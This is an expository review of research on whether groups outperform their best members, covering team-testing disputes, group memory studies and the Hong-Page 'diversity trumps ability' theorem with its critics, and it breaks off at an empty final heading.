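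Groups did better than individuals, and people who had worked in a group did better alone afterwards than people who had not. Working on one problem in a group was enough to produce this effect. On the second and third problems, those who had moved from a group to working alone did as well as the groups. On the fourth they did worse than the groups, because the groups that had stayed together for all four problems did exceptionally well.

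If a person can do as well as a group after working on a single problem in one, much of what the group gained must be something members can use on their own, most likely a better way of choosing equations or interpreting the answers. The best individuals in the earlier experiments were beginners without this group experience, so some of the groups' lead over them may have come from having learned more about how to do the task. Results on the fourth problem suggest that this doesn't explain the whole lead, since people who had learned from a group still did worse than groups that went on working together.

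## The case that groups rarely exceed what their members already know

Laughlin's groups beat the best individuals, but much of the earlier research had suggested that groups do not. The psychologist Gayle Hill reviewed that research in *Group versus Individual Performance* (1982), twenty years before the first letters-to-numbers experiment. She distinguished four comparisons: a group against a single person, against the most able of several people who worked separately, against those people's pooled answers, and against a mathematical model such as Lorge and Solomon's. The review focused on experiments that randomly assigned people to work in groups or alone.

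Hill found that groups generally did better than the average person, but often did worse than the best of the same number of people working separately, and often fell short of what pooling those people's answers would have achieved. This supported Steiner's idea of process loss. Hill also found some evidence of process gain, so the review doesn't show that groups never exceed their members' potential.

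*Quality of decisions* (1974) reports one of the experiments behind this view, in which 185 undergraduates worked on three economic problems, alone and in groups of five. The researchers compared the groups' decisions with the results of applying rules to the answers people had given separately. Groups that were new to the problems did better than a rule that took the most common answer, but worse than a rule that took the best member's answer and worse than Lorge and Solomon's formula.

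Sceptics conclude that groups mostly use discussion to choose among answers their members already have, and that they choose imperfectly. The sceptics' longest argument with their opponents was about class tests.

### 215 teams out of 222

Laboratory groups are usually strangers working briefly on a problem that means little to them. Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black wanted more realistic conditions, so their study, published in 1989, used student teams that had experience of working together and tested them on their course material. Each student took a multiple-choice and true-or-false test alone, and the team took the same test together immediately afterwards. Both scores counted towards the course grade. Of the 222 teams, 215 (97 per cent) scored higher than their best member.

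Michaelsen and colleagues presented this as an assembly bonus effect, the term Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow introduced in 1964 for a group result better than the members' separate efforts could produce.

Supporters of team teaching attribute groups' success to time spent together. *Getting Started with Team Learning*, a guide for teachers, argues that when teams stay together, their members come to trust each other, worry less about being wrong and challenge each other more. In a follow-up study by Watson and colleagues, students spent more than 30 hours in their groups, again with course grades at stake, and the results overwhelmingly favoured groups.

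Scott Tindale and James Larson replied in 1992 that a team can beat its best member without any assembly bonus. An invented example shows why. Suppose four students take a test of 50 true-or-false questions, and each has a 70 per cent chance of getting any question right, independently of the others. They then retake it as a team, using one of the decision schemes that Davis and Laughlin studied.

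| Who answers | Expected score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Average member | 35 |
| Top member of the four | about 38 |
| Team, majority wins (ties at random) | 39 |
| Team, truth-supported wins | 46 |
| Team, truth wins | 50 (rounded up from 49.6) |

A team that follows truth-supported wins ignores any member who is alone in having the right answer, and it never finds an answer that nobody had. It would still outscore its top member on nearly every test, because the top member gets about 12 questions wrong and the others can correct most of them. This can explain a result like Michaelsen's without appealing to trust or 30 hours of practice. In a real class, members tend to miss the same hard questions, so the team's lead would be smaller.

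Tindale and Larson ran computer simulations using the results that Michaelsen and colleagues reported in 1989, and concluded that those teams were very unlikely to have shown an assembly bonus. They also collected new data under similar conditions, analysed the answers question by question, and found that the groups fell short of the truth-wins level. They judged the 1989 results to be typical of laboratory groups.

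In their reply, Michaelsen and colleagues said that Tindale and Larson had applied the simulation incorrectly and exaggerated how well laboratory groups do. They criticized the new data as very limited and argued that the definition of a bonus was too strict to matter in practice. Tindale and Larson answered by restating their position.

### The same score, question by question

Suppose students A, B and C take a ten-question test alone and score 7, 6 and 5. On nine of the questions, at least one of them is right. They take the test again together and score 8. The table shows two ways this could happen.

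| Question | Right when working alone | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A, B and C | right | right |
| 4, 5 | A and B | right | right |
| 6 | A and C | right | right |
| 7 | A | right | right |
| 8 | B | right | wrong |
| 9 | C | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | nobody | wrong | right |
| Total | 9 by at least one member | 8 | 8 |

In both cases the group scores one point above its best member and one point below the truth-wins level. Michaelsen's teams also beat their best members, and Tindale and Larson's groups also fell short of the truth-wins level. Michaelsen and colleagues were right that a student would usually gain by joining the team, and Tindale and Larson were right that the team failed to use some of what its members knew.

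Group 2 is stronger evidence against the sceptics. It found the answer to question 10, which no member had found alone, but it lost two answers that members did have, so its total fell below the truth-wins level. A shortfall in total score therefore doesn't prove that discussion adds nothing, only that the group lost more answers than it gained.

Michaelsen's complaint about the simulations also has some merit. If three students score 7, 6 and 5 on a ten-question test, the number of questions that at least one of them got right could be anything from 7 to 10. If the two weaker students were right only where the strongest was, it is 7, and a group that scores 8 has exceeded the truth-wins level. If the students' knowledge is unrelated, it is about 9.4 on average, and the same group has fallen short. A simulation that starts from total scores has to assume how much the members' knowledge overlaps,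 and the result can depend on that assumption. Data on each question avoid this problem, though Michaelsen and colleagues considered Tindale and Larson's too limited to trust.

The truth-wins level also gives members credit for lucky guesses. If four students all guess on a true-or-false question, the chance that at least one is right is 94 per cent; with four options, it is 68 per cent. A group that gets such a question wrong has not lost any knowledge, because a member who guessed correctly cannot show the others why the answer is right. Guesses probably account for some of the gap between groups and the truth-wins level on tests like Michaelsen's.

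A teacher or manager cannot choose the truth-wins score instead of holding a meeting. They would need to know which member was right on each question, and anyone who knew that would already have the answers. The realistic alternatives are to ask the person who seems most able or to count votes. This supports Michaelsen's point about practice. But Michaelsen and colleagues claimed an assembly bonus, which requires a group to exceed any combination of its members' efforts, and beating the top scorer doesn't establish that.

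Stasson and Bradshaw (1995), in *Explanations of Individual-Group Performance Differences*, also found that groups beat their best member on the total score but often failed to match the best member on individual questions. They attributed this mainly to complementary knowledge, since members who know different things can cover for each other's weaknesses. They also allowed for some synergy from the interaction itself.

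### What pairs gain and lose

Singh (2002), in *Effectiveness of group interaction on conceptual standardized test performance*, gave students a 32-question multiple-choice test on electricity and magnetism. One set of 74 students took it alone and then, after a short break, in pairs they chose themselves. They had handed in their first answers and didn't know which were right. They averaged 55 per cent alone and 72.5 per cent in pairs.

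| Before the discussion | Share of all cases | Pair gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners right | 36% | 100% |
| One partner right | 38% | 78% |
| Neither partner right | 26% | 29% |

At least one partner was right in 74 per cent of cases, so the pairs were almost exactly at the truth-wins level. But they got there much as Group 2 reached its score of 8, with losses and gains that nearly cancelled out. They lost 22 per cent of the answers that only one partner had, or about 8 per cent of all cases, and in about 7.5 per cent of all cases they found the right answer when neither partner had it.

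Singh argues that the new right answers were not guesses. When both partners had chosen the same wrong option, the pair moved to the right answer 22 per cent of the time and to a different wrong one only 8 per cent of the time. Pairs switching at random would have landed on a wrong option more often than on the right one, because there are more wrong options. When the partners had chosen different wrong options, the figures were 34 and 14 per cent. Students said that talking helped them interpret the questions and find faults in their own reasoning.

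Having seen the test before doesn't explain the pairs' overall score, because another 27 pairs who took the test together first averaged 71.7 per cent. But Singh had no students take the test twice alone, as Laughlin's verbal-knowledge experiment did, so a student might have reached some of the new right answers on a second try without a partner.

The better partner didn't always benefit. Singh divided the students into thirds by their first score. Top-third students who worked with someone from the bottom third averaged 71 per cent alone and 72 per cent in their pairs. Those who worked with someone from the middle third averaged 74 per cent alone and 85 per cent in their pairs.

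Levy, Svoronos and Klinger (2023) made a similar comparison in *Two-Stage Examinations* with larger tests, university exams in which students first worked alone and then answered some of the same questions in groups. They calculated the score of an imaginary "super student" who gets the best mark that any member got on each question, which is the same as the truth-wins level. The groups beat their members' average by about as much as the top member did, and by about two-thirds as much as the super student did.

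These groups therefore roughly matched their top member on average, whereas nearly all of Michaelsen's teams beat theirs. A Vermont State University guide to two-stage exams describes an earlier paper by Levy and colleagues (2018) in which about half of the groups scored higher than their top member and half scored lower. Michaelsen's teams may have done better because they had worked together for longer, but the length of a test also matters. On a ten-question version of the true-or-false test above, luck would raise the top member's average score from 77 to 84 per cent without changing the team's. Without the two sets of data side by side, it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

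### Does a group know what its members know?

In 2003 the argument reached communication research through a set of essays in *Human Communication Research*. Charles Pavitt opened the exchange by attacking the idea of a transactive memory system, in which the members of a couple or team rely on each other to remember different things. Some researchers took this to mean that a group can "know" everything its members know.

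In *Do Interacting Groups Perform Better Than Aggregates of Individuals?*, Pavitt thought the idea that groups can exceed what their members know risked reviving the discredited notion of a group mind. Several studies had found that groups remember more than individuals do. Pavitt reanalysed them with the second of Lorge and Solomon's models, which applies to problems with several parts, and found that the groups had failed to pool their members' knowledge.

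Suppose two people taking a memory test each remember 10 words from a list of 20. If every word is equally easy to remember and their lapses are independent, their separate lists should contain 15 different words in total. A pair that recalls 13 words together has beaten each member's score but fallen two words short of that total.

People, however, remember the words at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle. Suppose that each person has an 80 per cent chance of remembering each of 10 easy words and a 20 per cent chance for each of 10 hard ones. Each still remembers 10 on average, but both partners tend to remember the same easy words. Between them they should now remember only 13.2, so a pair that recalls 13 has lost almost nothing. A researcher who ignores the differences between words will overestimate how much the group has lost.

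Hoppe tested Lorge and Solomon's model in an experiment on group memory. Once the calculation took account of a word's place in the list, the model predicted the recall of pairs and groups of three quite accurately, though it slightly overestimated the groups of three. Hoppe concluded that groups' advantage over individuals could be explained without assuming that members helped each other remember. Pavitt's groups did worse than the model predicted and Hoppe's did about as well as predicted, so neither result suggests a bonus from working together.

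Kathleen Propp's *In Search of the Assembly Bonus Effect* argued in response that the lack of evidence for the bonus could be due, at least in part, to a failure to conceive and measure the role of communication properly. A study that records only what members knew beforehand and what the group recalled afterwards doesn't measure how they talked. If some kinds of discussion produce gains and others produce losses, averaging them could hide the gains. This is a good reason to study discussions, but it isn't evidence that the bonus exists.

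*Potential benefits of communication in transactive memory systems*, another reply to Pavitt, offered a more definite mechanism. People who talk to each other can learn who knows what and rely on each other accordingly. Suppose two people can each memorise 10 words. If both study the same list of 20 words, they will remember many of the same ones. If they agree that one will learn the top half and the other the bottom half, they may remember all 20 between them. An experiment in which strangers study the same list separately, with no chance to divide the work, can't detect this benefit.

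Pavitt's *Why We Still Have to Be Reductionists About Group Memory* closed the exchange by extending the claim beyond memory, arguing that on most tasks with an objective standard of performance, groups do worse than the sum of their members' individual potential. By this point "reductionist" covered two different claims: that everything a group does is done by its members, which hardly anyone would deny, and that a group never achieves more than its members' separate efforts could. The second doesn't follow from the first. A student who sees why an answer is wrong after hearing a friend's objection has done the thinking, but might not have done it alone.

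Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that members' own numerical estimates became much more accurate during group discussion. Once the researchers allowed for this improvement, the groups' joint judgments were no better than the average of their members' estimates. The result fits Pavitt's view, because the joint judgment added nothing, but it also fits Propp's, because the members learned from talking. Laughlin, Carey and Kerr found that members also learned from working in groups on letters-to-numbers problems.

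### Where the objection meets Laughlin's results

Tindale and Larson's method needs a list of separate questions, which a letters-to-numbers problem doesn't have. If one person working alone begins by asking for A + E and another by asking for B + H, they have different evidence from then on, and each uses it to choose the next equation. A researcher therefore can't combine the third trial from one with the fourth from the other into a solution. The best result from separate efforts is that of the person who solves the problem in the fewest trials, and Laughlin's groups of three or more needed fewer trials than that person.

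A sceptic could still apply the item-by-item test to each trial. Before the discussion, each member would write down the equation they wanted to ask for, and the researcher would calculate how many codings each equation could be expected to rule out. If the group's equation was never better than the best member's proposal, the group would only be selecting from ideas its members already had. Even so, it could finish sooner than any member would alone, because a different person could have the best idea on each trial.

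Laughlin's card experiments recorded members' private guesses on each trial, and the results support the sceptics on this point, because very few of the rules that only the group had proposed were correct. Trial counts can't establish whether the same is true of letters-to-numbers problems. If it is, the groups would still meet Collins and Guetzkow's definition of an assembly bonus, since no combination of separate solutions would have been as quick, but no member would have had a better idea than they would have had alone.

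The sceptic can also include the cost of labour, which the trial count leaves out. Suppose again that a group of three needs 6 trials and the best of three individuals needs 8. Let *t* be the cost of a test and *w* the cost of one person's time for one trial, and assume that a joint trial takes no longer than a solo one.

| Who does the work | Trials paid for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Group of three | 6 | 6*t* + 18*w* |
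| Best person, working alone | 8 | 8*t* + 8*w* |
| Three people working separately until one finishes | 24 | 24*t* + 24*w* |

The group is cheaper than the best person only if a test costs more than five times as much as one person's time for a trial. If tests are free, the group uses more than twice the labour.

The group does much better than three people working separately. It needs a quarter as many tests, and even if the number of tests doesn't matter, it uses less labour as long as a joint trial takes less than a third longer than a solo one. The labour objection is therefore strongest when someone can identify the best person in advance and give them the whole problem. Laughlin's researchers identified the best individuals only after everyone had finished, so their results don't show whether anyone could have done so beforehand.

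## The claim that diversity can matter more than ability

Even a manager who could identify the most able people in advance might not want a team made up only of them. Lu Hong of Loyola University in Chicago and Scott Page of the University of Michigan made the best-known argument for this. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for work on a hard problem. All are capable, scoring between 60 and 90 per cent. The organisation could hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 people picked at random. Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random 20 do better, and sum up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

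The claim that diversity can matter more than ability is separate from Laughlin's, because his experiments did not vary diversity. Hong and Page compared groups with other groups, not with people working alone, using a computer simulation and a theorem instead of human participants. They studied cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for a solution. They thought race, gender or age might well influence these differences, but they left that link out of the model. They also warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust.

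### Ten solvers on a ring of numbers

In the simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A higher value stands for a better answer. A solver is a rule for moving round the ring, made up of three different step sizes between 1 and 12 in a fixed order.

Starting at point 500, the solver (1, 4, 11) checks point 501 and moves there if the value is higher. From its current point, it then tries a step of 4, then a step of 11, then a step of 1 again, and it stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. A solver's ability is the average value at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

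There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page ranked them all, then put the ten best in one group and ten random solvers in another. In each group, the first solver searched until it got stuck, the second continued from there, and so on around the group until no member could find a higher value.

In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working individually, and ten chosen at random averaged 85.6. Working as groups, the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten scored 94.7. The table gives the groups' scores averaged over 50 runs.

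| Group size | Step sizes allowed | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 1 to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group does better because the best solvers for a given ring resemble one another. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation and listed the nine best solvers for several rings. On the first ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible step sizes. Nine random solvers would use about eleven.

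A group can stop only at a point where no member's step leads to a higher value. If the step sizes were unrelated to the values on the ring, a group with five step sizes would get stuck at about one point in six, and a group with eleven at about one in twelve. The best solvers are the best because their steps suit the ring, but this advantage is too small to make up for the extra points where their group gets stuck.

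The simulation also leaves little room for ability to matter. In the typical run, the best of the 1,320 solvers averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Working in a group of ten added between six and nine points, so a group had more to gain from its members' differences than from having the strongest members. If the pool included some very poor solvers, picking members at random would be much riskier.

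### Four states and three solvers

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises the result at length but also gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The problem has four possible answers, or states: *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 respectively. Three solvers each start from one of the states and either move to a better one or stay put.

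| Starting state | Solver 1 ends at | Solver 2 ends at | Solver 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (1/4) | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* (1/2) | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* (3/4) | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* (1) | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Solver 1 is the best, and solvers 2 and 3 are equally good. The solvers then work in pairs, taking turns until both are stuck.

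| Starting state | Solvers 1 and 2 | Solvers 1 and 3 | Solvers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
| *b* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
| *c* | *d* | *d* | *c* |
| *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average value reached | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

Together, the two weaker solvers (2 and 3) beat the best one (solver 1). From *a*, solver 3 moves to *b* and gets stuck, and solver 2 then moves to *c*. Romaniega writes that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1, but this pair does. Solvers 1 and 2 together reach *d* from every starting point, because each can move where the other is stuck.

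Solver 3 adds nothing to solver 1 because, although the two differ, the only move solver 3 can make is one that solver 1 already makes. Difference helps only when it gets the group past a point where the others are stuck. Hong and Page similarly write that a person's expected contribution depends on who else is working on the problem. Solvers 2 and 3 have the same average when they work alone, so a test of individual ability could not show which is the better partner for solver 1.

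### What the theorem requires

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. Its assumptions, in words, are these:

1. There is one best answer, and all solvers value every answer in the same way.
2. A solver never moves to a worse answer, and once it has stopped, running it again changes nothing.
3. No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
4. At every answer except the best one, at least one solver in the pool will move on.
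5. One solver has a higher average than any other.

Hong and Page compared two groups of the same size. They formed the random group by drawing solvers from the pool one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. They formed the selected group by making a much larger number of draws and keeping only the solvers with the highest averages. They proved that, with probability one, there are sizes for the group and for the larger draw at which the random group does better.

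The three solvers above satisfy the assumptions, so they can serve as an example. Suppose each group has ten members. A random group can reach *d* from everywhere if it includes both solver 1 and solver 2. The chance that ten draws miss solver 1 is (2/3)^10, or 1.7 per cent, and the chance is the same for solver 2. About 96.5 per cent of random groups will therefore always find the best answer.

The selected group is the best ten of 100 draws. About 33 of the 100 will be solver 1, so the best ten will almost certainly all be copies of it. Ten copies get stuck wherever one does, so this group averages 0.75.

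The general proof has the same two parts. For every answer except the best, a large enough random group will include someone who can improve on it. A large enough draw will also contain so many copies of the best solver that the selected group includes nobody else.

### A missing condition

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both Hong and Page's theorem and their simulation. She first showed that the theorem is false as stated, because they had not ruled out ties.

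In Thompson's counterexample, *a* is worth 1, *b* and *c* are both worth 2, and *d* is worth 3. Solver 1 moves from *a* to *d* and otherwise stays put. Solver 2 moves from *a* or *b* to *c*, and solver 3 moves from *a* or *c* to *b*. At every answer except *d*, at least one solver moves, as the theorem requires. But a group that starts from *b* or *c* can only go back and forth between them, so the three solvers together do no better than solver 1 alone.

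Page replied in a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published Thompson's article. He wrote that the counterexample broke a condition in his 2007 book, *The Difference*, that some solvers can always find an answer of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book words the condition differently, stating that any answer except the best one is not a "local optimum" for some of the solvers.

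Whether that wording excludes the counterexample depends on the definition of a local optimum, and Hong and Page's paper uses two. In the description of the model, a local optimum is an answer from which a solver can find nothing higher. By that definition *b* is a local optimum for all three of Thompson's solvers, so the example violates the condition. In the theorem, a local optimum is an answer at which a solver's search can end. Solver 2's search never ends at *b*, so *b* is not a local optimum for solver 2, and the example satisfies the condition. Page probably had the right condition in mind, but the published theorem left it out.

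Daniel Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) argues that a simple tie-breaking rule solves the problem, since shoppers who like apples and oranges equally still manage to choose. Romaniega answers that choosing between *b* and *c* doesn't get anyone to *d*.

The tie-breaking rule rescues the theorem by excluding Thompson's counterexample. If everyone ranks *c* above *b*, solver 3 either moves from *c* to *b*, which is a worse answer, or stays at *c*, in which case nobody moves on from *c*. The theorem's assumptions rule out both. This is a small repair. Romaniega points out that people often can't tell which of two options is better, so near-ties may be common in practice.

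### How much the theorem adds to its assumptions

Thompson's second objection was that the corrected theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. If one solver sometimes fails and all the solvers together never do, the group obviously outperforms that solver.

Romaniega shortens the proof to make this clear. The best solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer, and by assumption another solver can improve on the answer where it gets stuck. If the two work together, they do at least as well as the best solver from every starting point, because nobody ever makes an answer worse, and they do better from at least one. The rest of Hong and Page's proof only shows that random draws will eventually include both of these solvers, and that the selected group will eventually consist of copies of the best one.

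An obvious theorem can still be useful, because it shows which assumptions are enough for a conclusion. Thompson quotes *The Difference* as saying that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". That is a fair description of the corrected theorem, but the same certainty does not extend to teams of people, because a proof cannot establish whether a given team meets the assumptions.

Grim and colleagues defend Hong and Page on different grounds, treating the simulation as the main evidence and the theorem as only a partial explanation of it. Their own runs strongly support the original finding. Across 1,000 random rings, groups of nine random solvers averaged 94.82, while groups of the nine best averaged 92.53. The random group scored higher in 97.6 per cent of runs.

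The theorem adds little to this defence because, as Thompson showed, the simulation does not meet the theorem's assumptions. If solvers can look at most 12 points ahead, a point that is higher than the next 12 traps every possible solver. On a ring of random values, about one point in 13 is like this, or roughly 150 of the 2,000. The theorem allows only one such point. Even a group of all 1,320 solvers would often stop short of the highest value, while in the theorem a large enough random group always finds it. The theorem and the simulation share the idea that similar solvers get stuck in the same places, but the theorem does not prove the simulation's result.

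### Copies of the same solver

Thompson's third objection is that the theorem doesn't describe hiring. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, and solver 1 is the best. The theorem compares a random group, formed by throwing the die 50 times, with the best 50 results from 10,000 throws. The random group will almost certainly include all six solvers, while the other will almost certainly be solver 1 repeated 50 times. An employer can't pick 50 people from six applicants or hire the same person 50 times.

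In the four-state example, the result depends on whether copies are allowed. Suppose an employer wants a pair from the three solvers. If copies are allowed, picking by ability gives two copies of solver 1, which average 0.75, while random pairs average about 0.81. If copies are not allowed, picking by ability gives solver 1 and either solver 2 or solver 3, who are tied for second place. If a coin toss decides between them, the pair averages 0.875, slightly better than random pairs of different solvers, which average about 0.854.

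Hong and Page knew that identical copies of the best solver were unrealistic. They wrote that the copies are a side effect of the simplified version of the theorem, which has a finite number of possible answers. In the general version, the best solvers are only similar. Romaniega replies that the general version must also assume that the best solvers cluster close to the very best one, so the proof still assumes their similarity.

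This objection does not apply to the simulation, which contains 1,320 different solvers and no copies. The best solvers are still similar to one another. Romaniega also objects that Hong and Page never compared the two groups in their hiring example, the top scorers and the random 20. That is true of the theorem, but the simulation did compare groups formed in those two ways.

Another problem, which also affects the simulation, is that Hong and Page measured only where a search ended, so a group got no credit for sharing out the work. In reality, people who think alike can split up a long problem, check more cases and finish sooner. Thompson writes that ten copies of a house-painting program will paint the same wall ten times, while ten people will divide up the walls. Romaniega similarly argues that under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of a brilliant mathematician would be no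 more use than one.

### Randomness or variety

Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result, but suggested that randomness, rather than diversity, might explain it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test this explanation, Thompson built groups of ten with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. If diversity were the cause, these groups should have beaten the random ones, but all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

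The problem is largely the diversity measure, which compares two solvers position by position. The solvers (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, although they use the same three steps. The three solvers (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) would get the highest possible diversity score, yet none can look more than three points ahead.

Grim and colleagues looked instead at how many of the available step sizes a group covers. Groups they built to cover as many as possible did significantly better than random ones. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, makes the case at length in *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, Singer shows that on some measures of diversity, diverse groups are clearly stronger than random groups.

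Variety explains the random group's success in this model, and random selection is an easy way to get it. Thompson's own lists also support this explanation. In the run that Thompson printed, with steps of up to 20, the ten best solvers had only ten different step sizes between them, while the ten random solvers had 19.

Thompson also objected to the label "diversity." The measure records how much two solvers disagree, so it could just as well be called hostility, and the simulation would then seem to show that hostile teams do best. Measuring diversity by step sizes partly answers this objection, because a new step size lets the group examine points it could not reach before, which has nothing to do with hostility. But nobody has shown that a measurable difference between people, such as having studied another subject, works like a new step size. Researchers would have to establish that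 for each kind of difference by studying real teams.

### Problems on which the best group wins

On a ring of random values, the best solvers are mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues listed the step sizes of the nine best solvers on 100 random rings and found that each size appeared about equally often, so a solver that did well on one ring had no advantage on the next. An expert on cars' fuel economy, by contrast, should be able to judge next year's models as well as this year's.

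Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother to model problems that reward expertise. They gave random values to only some of the points and drew straight lines between them, so that neighbouring points had similar values and the ring had hills and valleys. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points that got random values. On these rings, the same solvers repeatedly did well. A solver with a step of 1 can climb any slope to the top, and a step of 12 gives the best chance of jumping over a valley. At a smoothing factor of 10, nearly all of the best solvers used both steps.

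The random group's lead shrank as the rings became smoother and disappeared at a smoothing factor of about 4. Beyond that, the nine best solvers did slightly but consistently better than nine random ones, scoring 76.0 against 75.6 at a smoothing factor of 6.

Grim and colleagues then changed other parts of the model, and several of the changes favoured the random group again:

- On a ring with a smoothing factor of 8, random solvers took the lead once the step sizes could be as large as 24. Roughly, they did better whenever the largest step was at least three times the smoothing factor.
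- In Hong and Page's procedure, members search one after another. If all of them search from the same point at the same time and the group adopts the best result, random groups do much better. Hong and Page had reported that the procedure didn't seem to matter.
- Larger groups favoured random solvers, and smaller groups favoured the best.

Groups that mixed the best solvers with random ones often beat groups made up entirely of either kind. This fits the four-state example, where the strongest pair combines the best solver with a weaker one that can move from the state where the best solver gets stuck. Hong and Page also wrote that an ideal group would have members who are both able and diverse.

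"Diversity trumps ability" holds only in the sense that, under some conditions, a random group outperforms a group of the best individuals. This is not a rule for choosing people. To apply it, an employer would need to know how far skill carries over from one problem to the next, how many methods the applicants know between them, and how the team will work together. An employer who knew all this could probably choose a better group than a random one.

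Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed both the ring model and an earlier version that represents answers as strings of binary digits. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, they concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither model gives reliable evidence of whether or when it does. Grim and colleagues' results support their doubt about when, because whether the diverse or the more able group wins depends on model settings that nobody has matched to a real problem.

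### Other models of diversity and ability

Researchers who used different models also found that whether diversity matters more than ability depends on the task. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan and colleagues (2012) simulated groups that used clues like smell and appearance to decide which of two options was better, such as which patch held more food. In three sets of simulations, they varied the members' diversity and individual ability and identified conditions that favoured each. They also summarised earlier research, in which diversity had mattered more than individual ability for estimating a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

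That summary is hard to reconcile with the hiring example, in which the organisation wants to solve a hard problem. It also fits the difference between averaging estimates and searching for a solution. When people estimate a quantity, their errors can cancel out, as with Gordon's weights. A member who has no idea how to solve a mathematical problem has no error to cancel and may have no useful step to offer.

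*The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* considers teams facing a problem with a very large number of possible answers, of which each member can explore only some. It proves that a pair can solve a problem that neither member could solve alone, but that a team of any size may fail if its members are not creative enough. Hong and Page's theorem rules out this failure for large enough teams through its fourth assumption, that someone in the pool can always improve on an answer that is not the best.

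Hong and Page also left out communication and learning. In their model, a solver's step sizes never change, however long it works with others. Gomez and Lazer's *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (2019) simulated people who pass on what they learn, and distinguished differences in ability from differences in knowledge. Mixing people with different abilities worked best over every length of time. When people differed in knowledge, keeping similar people together worked better in the long run, because it preserved more variety in the network as a whole. Sharing makes people's knowledge more alike, so they have less to gain from further sharing.

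### From solvers to citizens

Hong and Page's result soon spread beyond research on problem solving. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) announced that a diverse group was more likely to outperform "a team of the best and brightest". Page, in *Making the Difference* (2007), used the argument to defend companies' spending on diversity programmes. Thompson found that NASA and the US Geological Survey had cited the result, and Grim and colleagues mention a brief to the US Supreme Court that used it to support diversity in the armed forces. In Hong and Page's model, though, the "best and brightest" on a random ring are the solvers that happened to suit that ring.

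The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the result to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2012) and later works. She argues that cognitive diversity matters more to a group's success than its members' average ability. Because nobody can predict which political problems will come up or which points of view will help solve them, the easiest way to secure enough diversity is to include everyone. She concludes that democracy, in the form of open discussion followed by a majority vote, should tend to produce better decisions than rule by a few.

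Romaniega objects that Landemore, like Page, leaves out some of the theorem's conditions. Landemore finds it remarkable that people who think differently can outperform "a bunch of Einsteins", but the theorem assumes that one Einstein sometimes fails and that a group of them does no better than one.

Landemore also argues that one more uninformed voice can at most delay a good decision, because discussion will filter out bad ideas. This is true in the model, where no solver ever moves to a worse answer. That condition rules out even one harmful mistake, so it is much stricter than requiring only that people be "relatively smart", as Landemore describes it. If voters sometimes persuade each other of something false, we cannot conclude from the model that adding more of them is harmless.

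To show how much depends on this condition, Romaniega proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity". One group is less diverse, but its members never make an answer worse. The other is much more diverse, but one of its members moves from one particular answer to a worse one. Romaniega also assumes that the search ends if one member's move exactly reverses the previous member's. Under these assumptions, the able group always finds the best answer and the diverse group sometimes doesn't.

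Suppose a group is at *b*, one member mistakenly moves to *a*, and another moves back to *b*. The group has gone in a circle, so it gives *b* as its final answer, even if a third member could have moved on to *c*. The diverse group loses partly because a single disagreement ends its search. Real groups sometimes give up like this, but they can also carry on. Romaniega says the rival theorem has no social content either, and uses it to show that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. The theorem shows this well, but it is no better a guide to choosing a committee than the original.

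Romaniega also sees a contradiction in Landemore's argument. In Hong and Page's model, a group stops only when every member is stuck at the same answer, so it always ends in agreement, whereas Landemore accepts that real discussion rarely does. This seems less damaging than Romaniega suggests, because Landemore presents the argument as a simplified model and a benchmark for judging institutions, and someone can learn from a simplified model without believing everything it implies. But an argument by analogy with such a model is less certain than a mathematical proof.

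Landemore's reasoning about uncertainty doesn't need the theorem. If nobody knows which knowledge a future decision will require, excluding people is risky, but so is including people who make harmful mistakes. Romaniega notes that the same uncertainty could justify admitting only people above some level of competence. The model can't settle which risk is greater because it includes no one who makes things worse.

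### Everyone has to recognise a better answer

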